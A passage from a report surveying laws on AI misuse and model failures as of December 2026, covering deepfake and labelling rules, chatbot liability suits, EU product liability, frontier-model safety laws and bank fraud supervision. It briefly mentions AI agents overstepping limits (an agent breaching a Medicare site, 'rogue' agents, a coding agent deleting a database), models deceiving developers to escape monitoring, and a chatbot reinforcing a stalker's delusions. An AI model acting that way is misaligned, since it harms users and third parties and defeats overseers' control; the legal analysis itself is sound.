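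The EU's Digital Services Act combines both approaches. Every hosting service must let people report illegal content, and can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and fails to act promptly. Member states may not require it to monitor everything its users post. Only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's Grok case is based on this duty.

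That duty extends to companies that help people find harmful tools. EUbusiness reports that, as the nudification ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they have assessed the risk that they are spreading nudification apps, and what they do to stop users, including children, from downloading them. The apps' operators may be hard to locate, but they depend on a few stores and search engines that European regulators can reach.

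### Labelling duties

Labelling laws require people or companies to disclose that content is artificial, whether or not anyone intends harm.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers who publish a deepfake must tell the audience that it is artificial, though for evidently artistic or satirical works, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

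These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, though providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An authority need only show that a required mark or notice was missing, which is far easier than proving fraud. But the exemption for personal use applies here as well, so a private individual who forges a news bulletin may have no duty to label it, and fraudsters who do have that duty are unlikely to comply.

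China's measures, in force since 1 September 2025, involve more of the companies through which a file passes. They require two kinds of label. One is visible or audible to people, such as a caption on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and includes a code for the company whose service made it. Platforms then check what users upload:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
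|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made the file | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and the measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling. A user can ask a service for a file without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months, which gives investigators a lead if the file is later used in a fraud. The measures set no fines of their own and rely on the penalties in China's existing internet laws.

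The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, also runs enforcement campaigns that each focus on one subject for several months. One against the misuse of AI began in April 2025. The first phase targeted the supply of tools, including "one-click undressing" programs, services that cloned faces or voices without consent, and online lessons in how to use them. The second targeted what people made with AI, such as rumours, pornography and impersonations. By June the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts, and removing over 960,000 items.

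The numbers show that a government can remove a great deal of material quickly when it doesn't have to prove each user's intent, but not how many of the products reappeared under other names or whether fraud declined. The category of "rumours" can also include true or merely unwelcome statements about the authorities. Fast removal can suppress these too, and the totals don't count them separately.

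### Offenders and models out of reach

Most of these laws work best against people who have something to lose in the country that passed them. A British prosecutor can charge someone who asks a foreign website for a fake image, because the request offence applies wherever the operator is. But the operator may be anonymous, paid in cryptocurrency and living in a country that will not extradite. The romance-baiting compounds in Southeast Asia present the same problem on a larger scale.

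A company that hosts an AI service and keeps account records can help to identify offenders even when its safeguards have failed. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn write in posts on the technology site Techdirt that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X itself. People depicted in such images have sued xAI, which has also sued one of its users.

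Those records do not exist when someone runs an open-weight model at home. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not from its prohibitions or labelling duties. According to the preamble to the nudification ban, corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, taking account of how the provider released it. This is sensible, because a developer can't repair copies on other people's computers. The ban may also leave a gap, because it covers AI systems, and model weights without an interface may not count as one. Someone who adapts the weights for nudification and offers the result to customers would clearly be a provider, but is often the hardest party to find.

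Laws that require AI-generated content to be labelled have the same weakness, because people who run an open-weight model can usually switch off its watermark. If the police catch them, they may face an additional charge for doing so.

### Free speech

Several of these laws restrict speech, and in the United States the First Amendment protects much false speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of laws that single out political content. In 2024 California banned distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the months before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged the law. It allowed labeled parody, but the label's text had to be so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls' video. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

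Defenders of such laws reply that a fake can do damage before anyone can answer it, as the fake announcement of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal might have done in a closer Irish election. That argument is fairly strong for false statements about when or whether people can vote, which voters can't easily check in time. It is weaker for mockery of a politician, which most viewers recognise. A narrow law against false information about voting would have covered the New Hampshire robocall but not Kohls's video.

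Laws on intimate images have a better chance in court because they protect privacy and don't require an official to decide whether the content is misleading. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. But that decision concerned real images. A fake image reveals no private fact about the person's body, so the argument for banning it depends more on humiliation and the use of a real person's identity.

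Minnesota has since gone further with a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick, who edits Techdirt, thinks people should shun both these apps and Grok's undressing of strangers, but he considers the law far too broad and believes xAI has a good case. The wording of such a law matters because a ban on any tool capable of undressing someone could reach general image editors, while one limited to dedicated services would have missed Grok.

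The EU addressed this objection in advance. In the law's preamble, it accepts that the nudification ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but defends the ban as closely tailored. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent, and providers of general tools need only take reasonable and adequate precautions. Those limits make the rule easier to defend, but they also leave some abusive pictures legal under the AI Act.

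Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that someone could use a false complaint under the Take It Down Act to remove lawful material, such as journalism or consensual pornography. Platforms have 48 hours to decide on a complaint. They risk a penalty if they wrongly refuse it, but the Act protects them if they wrongly remove something in good faith. The person who posted the material has no guaranteed right to have it restored. Supporters answer that delay does lasting damage to real victims and that each complaint requires a signed statement. Both points are fair, and a right of appeal after removal would address much of the objection without slowing the first response.

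Congress may soon have to decide a similar question for a wider range of deepfakes. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill to let people report AI-generated deepfakes for removal. A few senators had raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote.

### The main rules in December 2026

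| Rule and whom it binds | What authorities must show | Highest sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud: the fraudster | A scheme and intent to defraud, using electronic communication | Usually 20 years in prison | In force |
| Fake intimate images, England and Wales: whoever creates or requests one | Intent, with no consent and no reasonable belief in it | Six months in prison | In force since 6 February 2026 |
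| Take It Down Act: whoever publishes a fake intimate image | Knowing publication without consent, with harm intended or caused (for adults) | Two years in prison; three if the victim is a minor | In force since May 2025 |
| EU nudification ban: providers and professional users | For providers, intended purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards; for users, purpose | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
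| UK offence on image generators: makers and suppliers | The tool was made or supplied for that use | Criminal conviction | Enacted in 2026; police guidance issued in October |
| FTC's "means and instrumentalities" theory: toolmakers | Deceptive material, an inherently deceptive product, or reason to know of unlawful use | An order restricting the business | Still available; Rytr order withdrawn in December 2025 |
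| Take It Down Act: platforms | A valid request and no removal within 48 hours | Over $50,000 per violation | Applies since 19 May 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act: platforms | Inadequate risk assessment or precautions | £18 million or 10% of revenue | Illegal-content duties in force since March 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act: very large platforms | Failure to assess or reduce systemic risks | 6% of turnover | In force |
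| EU labelling duties: providers and deployers | A missing mark or disclosure | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Apply since 2 August 2026; marking by older systems since 2 December |
| China's labelling measures: AI services, platforms, app stores and users | A missing, altered or forged label, or a failure to check | Penalties under other internet laws | In force since 1 September 2025 |

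## Laws aimed at model failures

When a model fails, there is often no offender to prosecute or illegal image to remove, but the injured person can claim compensation, usually under rules much older than AI. These claims mostly concern ordinary harm, such as a wrong medical answer or a false accusation. Newer laws require some developers to test their models and report incidents, whether or not anyone sues. Most of these duties concern possible disasters, or systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit.

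### How a claim over a chatbot's answer works

The parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Nothing in the article suggests misuse, so the case illustrates what a family has to prove after a model failure.

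In a negligence claim, they would have to show four things:

1. OpenAI owed its users a duty to take reasonable care.
2. It fell short of that duty, perhaps by not testing how the model handles questions about stopping medication.
3. This lapse caused the death.
4. The law compensates for this kind of loss, as it does for a death.

All of this depends on how the company behaved. If OpenAI had tested the model thoroughly and such wrong answers were rare, the family could still lose.

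A claim for defective design concerns the product instead. Liability is strict, so the family need not prove carelessness. California courts apply two tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine describe ChatGPT this way. Under the second, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and once the family shows that the design contributed to the death, the company has to justify the design. The family might argue that the chatbot should refer users to a doctor instead of drawing up withdrawal schedules. OpenAI might reply that many people who cannot easily see a doctor benefit from detailed answers about medicines.

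To prove failure to warn, the family would have to show that the company knew or could have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, that it did not warn them properly, and that a better warning would likely have changed what the user did. The last point could be difficult to prove in a case like the one in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, in which a man says that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. ChatGPT already carried a general notice that it can make mistakes, so he would probably have to explain why a stronger one would have sent him to hospital.

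Lawyers usually make all these claims at once. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes its design and warning claims under both strict liability and negligence. One reason is that courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, a choice that Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes. Strict liability generally covers only products, so if a judge decides that a chatbot is a service, only the negligence claims may remain.

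The choice of claim can also affect which evidence plaintiffs can use. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for teenagers in distress, Metz reports. California does not let plaintiffs use such later improvements to prove negligence, but allows them as evidence of a defect under strict liability.

### Garcia and the line between product and speech

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first prominent case of this kind in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after long conversations on Character.AI, an app in which users chat with fictional characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google for strict liability and negligence. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

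In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app, while a character's opinion about politics would count as an expression within it. A chatbot's tendency to agree with everything is harder to classify, because it is a design feature that consists entirely of what the chatbot says.

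Conway also held that Google could be liable as a component maker because it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. If other courts agree, a developer that works closely with a deployer may be liable for an application it does not run.

On free speech, the judge was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the American free speech organisation FIRE, argues that she overlooked the developers, who make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model. This argument is persuasive where a developer has deliberately shaped how a model discusses a subject, but much less so for a hallucinated dosage that nobody at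 the company intended.

Developers who make this argument could also lose another defence. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and a company that describes a chatbot's output as its own expression can hardly say that somebody else provided it. The Congressional Research Service has examined whether Section 230 could cover generative AI.

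Plaintiffs have already won against social media companies by focusing on design. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction after her lawyers presented it as a product liability problem, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would apply product liability law directly to AI systems, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* notes.

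Garcia's case will not resolve the issue, because in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms. The companies also agreed to settle related cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's order is therefore an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts may follow or ignore.

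JURIST also quotes law professor John McGinnis, who opposes strict liability because courts see the harm in front of them but not AI's benefits to everyone else. His concern is reasonable for medical information, which may help many people for each one it harms. It is weaker for a companion app aimed at teenagers, and California's risk-benefit test already lets a company present evidence of the benefits.

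Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. Such a filing normally halts lawsuits against the company and leaves people with claims to wait alongside its other creditors. Victims of a small developer may therefore recover little unless they can also sue a larger company.

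### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In February 2026 the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated their case with eleven others so that one judge could manage them all. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion for coordination described eight of these cases, including five in which people aged 16 to 48 died.

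Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that there were about two dozen suits by late July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The proceedings could last for years and have not yet produced a ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused any of the deaths.

In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. A state case concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same conversations may have harmed both the user and a third party.

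### When the harm depends on the user's choice

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's death had other causes. It says he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In California, the family has to show that a defect was a substantial factor in his death. A defect doesn't meet that test if he would have died in the same way without it. Earlier suicidal thoughts make the claim harder to prove but don't defeat it, since a product can make an existing danger worse.

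General research is little help in deciding whether a chatbot's answers caused a user's actions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness and others in which they deepened it, and says the long-term effects on mental health are not well understood. The user's chat history is much better evidence because it records what the chatbot wrote and how the user replied, but it can't show what the user would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

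OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms of use. According to Metz, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine was "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". In product liability law, "misuse" means using a product in a way its maker did not intend, whatever the user's purpose, so a distressed teenager can misuse a chatbot without meaning to harm anyone.

In California, this kind of misuse defeats a claim completely only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise, the user's share of the fault may reduce the damages. OpenAI would find it hard to call such use unforeseeable, because it has estimated how many users discuss suicide with ChatGPT. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), writing from the perspective of defence lawyers in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, expect plaintiffs to present the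 harm as the result of a design choice, and disclaimers to get little attention at trial.

The defence is stronger when the user deliberately attacked someone else. A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Much may depend on how specific the signs in the conversations were, because a company that could foresee some violence among hundreds of millions of users did not necessarily foresee this shooting.

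In another case, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false clinical reports, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. If true, her claims involve both misuse and model failure, since the man was harassing her and the chatbot confirmed beliefs it should have questioned. Days after she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order can prevent harm before anyone has decided who was at fault, and it means the company can't say it didn't know about this user.

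### Proving a defect when the answers vary

A fault in a chatbot can be harder to find after an accident than a cracked rung in a ladder, because a chatbot may answer the same message safely 99 times and dangerously once. If an expert sends a message 100 times and gets only safe answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The expert would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. The company may also have replaced the model by then, so the plaintiff needs access to the old version, its system prompt and the user's earlier chats.

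Plaintiffs can avoid part of this problem by comparing designs instead of trying to reproduce one answer. Suppose the existing design gives a dangerous answer in 10 of 10,000 similar conversations and a practical alternative does so in 3. The alternative would have prevented 70% of the dangerous answers, so it would more likely than not have prevented the one in question, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. If the alternative gave 6 dangerous answers, the chance would be only 40%, and the plaintiff would need more evidence, such as proof that the alternative handles some feature of this conversation especially well.

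Usually only the company has such figures. A developer that tests several designs may create the best evidence against itself, which gives developers an incentive not to test, although a developer that tested nothing looks careless. Strict liability weakens this incentive only slightly, since the plaintiff still needs evidence of a defect.

### False statements about people

Product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage. The usual claim for a false accusation is defamation, which requires a false statement of fact that reaches someone other than its subject and harms the subject's reputation. In the United States the plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

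Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, sets them out. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could invent things, had seen warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He also admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

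The judge rejected the argument that it was negligent to release a model known to make errors, because it would make the company liable for every mistake however much care it took, which amounts to strict liability. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves a gap. Walters's reputation was unharmed only because Riehl checked the answer, and a job applicant could be harmed if an employer believed a false one. Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, there is little left to litigate, and that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

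Another case went further in July 2026, when a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with his suit against Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes the judge as calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", although the decision applied ordinary precedents. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and cites the chatbot as his source. The judge would not dismiss this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence, but a chatbot's account of its own programming is poor evidence because it may be another hallucination.

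Actual malice is hard to apply to a model because no employee reads an answer before the user does. But once someone has told the company about a particular falsehood, people there know it is false, and continuing to publish it looks much more like recklessness.

### Businesses and lawyers who pass on an error

A deployer can be liable even if it had no part in building the model. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Another page of the site explained that the airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to give him a refund.

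Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia understood this as a suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected it in February 2024. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website less than another. The decision does not bind other courts. It also doesn't explain how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been generative AI, but the reasoning would apply either way. California has since passed a law, AB 316, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

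Courts can sanction lawyers who file invented citations without waiting for a victim to sue. US federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the other side and the court questioned them.

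In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. It refused to award costs to the opposing side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications. Courts can also refer a lawyer to the professional regulator, as the English High Court did in *Al-Haroun*. These sanctions penalize the person best able to check a citation, but they do not make the AI tool more accurate.

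### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and extends strict liability along the distribution chain and to anyone who substantially modifies a system, as K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains. Importers can be liable when a manufacturer is outside the EU, which matters for customers of American and Chinese developers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. Member states have to put the directive into effect through national legislation.

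An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. These rules could greatly help people harmed by a chatbot whose answers vary, because the company would have to disclose its test results or risk losing the case.

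The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used for work. A European family in the Raines' position could therefore bring a claim. The directive would not cover Moffatt, whose overpriced ticket was a purely financial loss, or a business whose coding agent deleted its customer database.

It is still unsettled whether a false answer is a defect in the software. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a reader who injured her skin after an Austrian newspaper advised applying grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information as such. But a chatbot's software produces the advice, while a newspaper only carries it, so the stronger argument is that a dangerous answer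 can reveal a defect in the software.

Misuse by an outsider does not reduce the company's liability to the victim if a defect in the product also contributed to the damage. If a prompt injection succeeds against a company's assistant, the company could therefore owe full compensation for damage the directive covers, although it may be able to recover money from the attacker. The injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation.

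The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume in some cases that the fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal leaves the largest gap for discrimination and purely financial losses, where claimants still depend on each country's ordinary law.

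### EU duties before harm occurs

The AI Act's strictest requirements on errors apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that help select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who is eligible for public services. These requirements usually do not cover general chatbots, but they could cover a system that summarises care notes differently for men and women if an authority used it to decide who gets care.

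The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and make the system resilient to faults, hostile inputs and tampering with its training data. Their risk assessments must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour, such as an official accepting every recommendation without reading it. These duties therefore cover carelessness and some attacks as well as model failure.

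None of these requirements apply yet. The amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices.

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must document their models and give deployers the information they need, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first two are mainly misuse and the last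 is model failure, but developers assess all four in one process. This is sensible because the same tests often show both what an attacker could do with a model and what the model might do on its own.

### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

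The definition of catastrophic risk covers both misuse and failure. It includes a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, one that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades its developer's control. But it applies only to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A death like Adam Raine's is far below that threshold. Another California law, SB 243, addresses such cases more directly. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol against suicidal content and lets injured people sue.

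Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare site does not seem to qualify, since it injured nobody and, according to the company, the agent was only looking for a statistic. If the law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it told Australia, but the report would have gone to California.

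New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law covers. These companies may worry more about publicity and later lawsuits, in which a plaintiff could use a broken safety promise as evidence of carelessness.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law also takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. An outside auditor can find that a company has not followed its own framework, which a regulator cannot tell from reading a published document. It is less clear how an auditor would decide whether the framework was good enough, since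 GovAI found no agreed way to judge even the safeguards against biological misuse.

### Consumer protection and the FTC inquiries

The FTC can act against an AI developer without an AI-specific law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

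To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. It would not have to prove intent, a defect or an injury to any particular user. The inquiries can cover both misuse and model failure, because a company may have exaggerated how well its product resists use by criminals or how reliably it behaves. They also avoid the weakness in the Rytr case, because a company is plainly responsible for what it says about its product's safety.

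State attorneys general are already making similar arguments in court. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The complaints also cite "rogue" agents and the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. These suits may be easier to win than the Raines' because the states can rely on what OpenAI advertised and do not have to explain one person's death. But they may do less for the families, since penalties usually go to the state.

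### The main rules on model failures in December 2026

| Trigger | Person bound | Proof | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless conduct that causes harm (US negligence law) | Developer, deployer or user | Duty, lack of care, causation and harm | Damages | In force; ChatGPT cases pending |
| Injury from a defective product or poor warning (US state law) | Maker and sellers, possibly the model's supplier | Defect and causation; for warnings, a known or knowable danger | Damages | *Garcia* settled in January 2026; *Raine* pending |
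| False statement that harms a reputation (US defamation law) | Publisher, possibly the developer | Negligence, or actual malice for public figures | Damages | *Walters* lost in 2025; *Starbuck* continues |
| Wrong information from a company's chatbot (*Moffatt*, Canada) | Deployer | Lack of care and reasonable reliance | Damages | Decided in February 2024 |
| Invented citations in court papers | Lawyers and litigants | No proper check; bad faith for some sanctions | Fines, costs or referral to a regulator | In force |
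| Injury, property damage or loss of private data (EU Product Liability Directive) | Manufacturers, importers and those who modify a product | Defect, damage and causation, with some presumptions | Damages | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| High-risk AI system on the EU market | Mainly providers | A required control is missing | €15 million or 3% of turnover | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
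| General-purpose model on the EU market | Developers | Intentional or negligent breach of duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Frontier model from a large developer (California, New York, Illinois) | Developers with revenue above $500 million in California and New York | A missing framework, report or, in Illinois, audit | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York | California in force; others from January 2027; Illinois audits from 2028 |
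| Misleading or unfair conduct towards consumers (FTC Act) | Companies | A misleading claim that matters to consumers, or unfair harm | Orders; fines mainly for breaking them | Inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI open |

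## How financial supervisors deal with both

The same supervisors deal with both misuse and model failure at banks. They expect a bank to keep criminals out and its own software accurate, and they use different tools for each.

This section uses an invented example of a bank with offices in London, Singapore and New York. One week, a criminal uses an AI-generated face to open an account at the bank, poses as a police officer, and persuades a customer of another bank to pay £8,000 into the account. In another week, the bank's chatbot, which is built on an outside developer's model, wrongly tells a customer that she can close a fixed-term savings account early without a penalty. She closes it and loses £600 in interest.

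### Opening the account

A bank that opens accounts through a phone app usually asks the applicant to photograph an identity document and record a short video. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, compares its photo with the face in the video, and runs a liveness check to test whether a live person is on camera. The bank also checks the name against sanctions lists and the phone's location against the stated address.

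A criminal can use a generated face to invent a person or copy a real one. An invented person should fail if the bank reads the chip in a modern passport, because the issuing government has digitally signed the photo stored there. A copied face can pass that check if the criminal also has the real person's passport. The bank then has to detect that the video did not come from a camera, since criminals can use software to feed a recording into the app.

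India's advisory of June 2026 urges banks and payment companies to add deepfake detection to these checks immediately. The advisory also advises people to lock their biometric data where they can and to report fraud quickly so authorities can freeze the money, The New Indian Express reports. Detectors are worth adding, but they miss too many new fakes for a bank to rely on one alone.

### Reporting a suspicion

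If the New York office suspects that a customer is a fraudster, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days and without telling the customer. On 13 November, FinCEN (2024) issued an alert about deepfakes that target financial institutions. The reports it had received indicated that fraudsters were using generative AI to open accounts and funnel money through them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN alert fraud schemes using generative artificial intelligence* (2024).

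American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* lists some warning signs. During a live check, an applicant might blame a glitch and ask to switch to another way of communicating, or a reverse-image search might find the applicant's face in an online gallery of AI-generated portraits. Other signs come from account activity, such as a new account that suddenly sends many payments to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges. These may stay useful longer, because a better image generator does not change what the criminal needs the account for.

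FinCEN also asks banks to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in such reports so that its analysts can find them. This should produce better data than the FBI's keyword searches of victims' complaints, because trained staff choose the label. But the data include only the fakes that banks notice, and a report doesn't stop a payment or compensate anyone.

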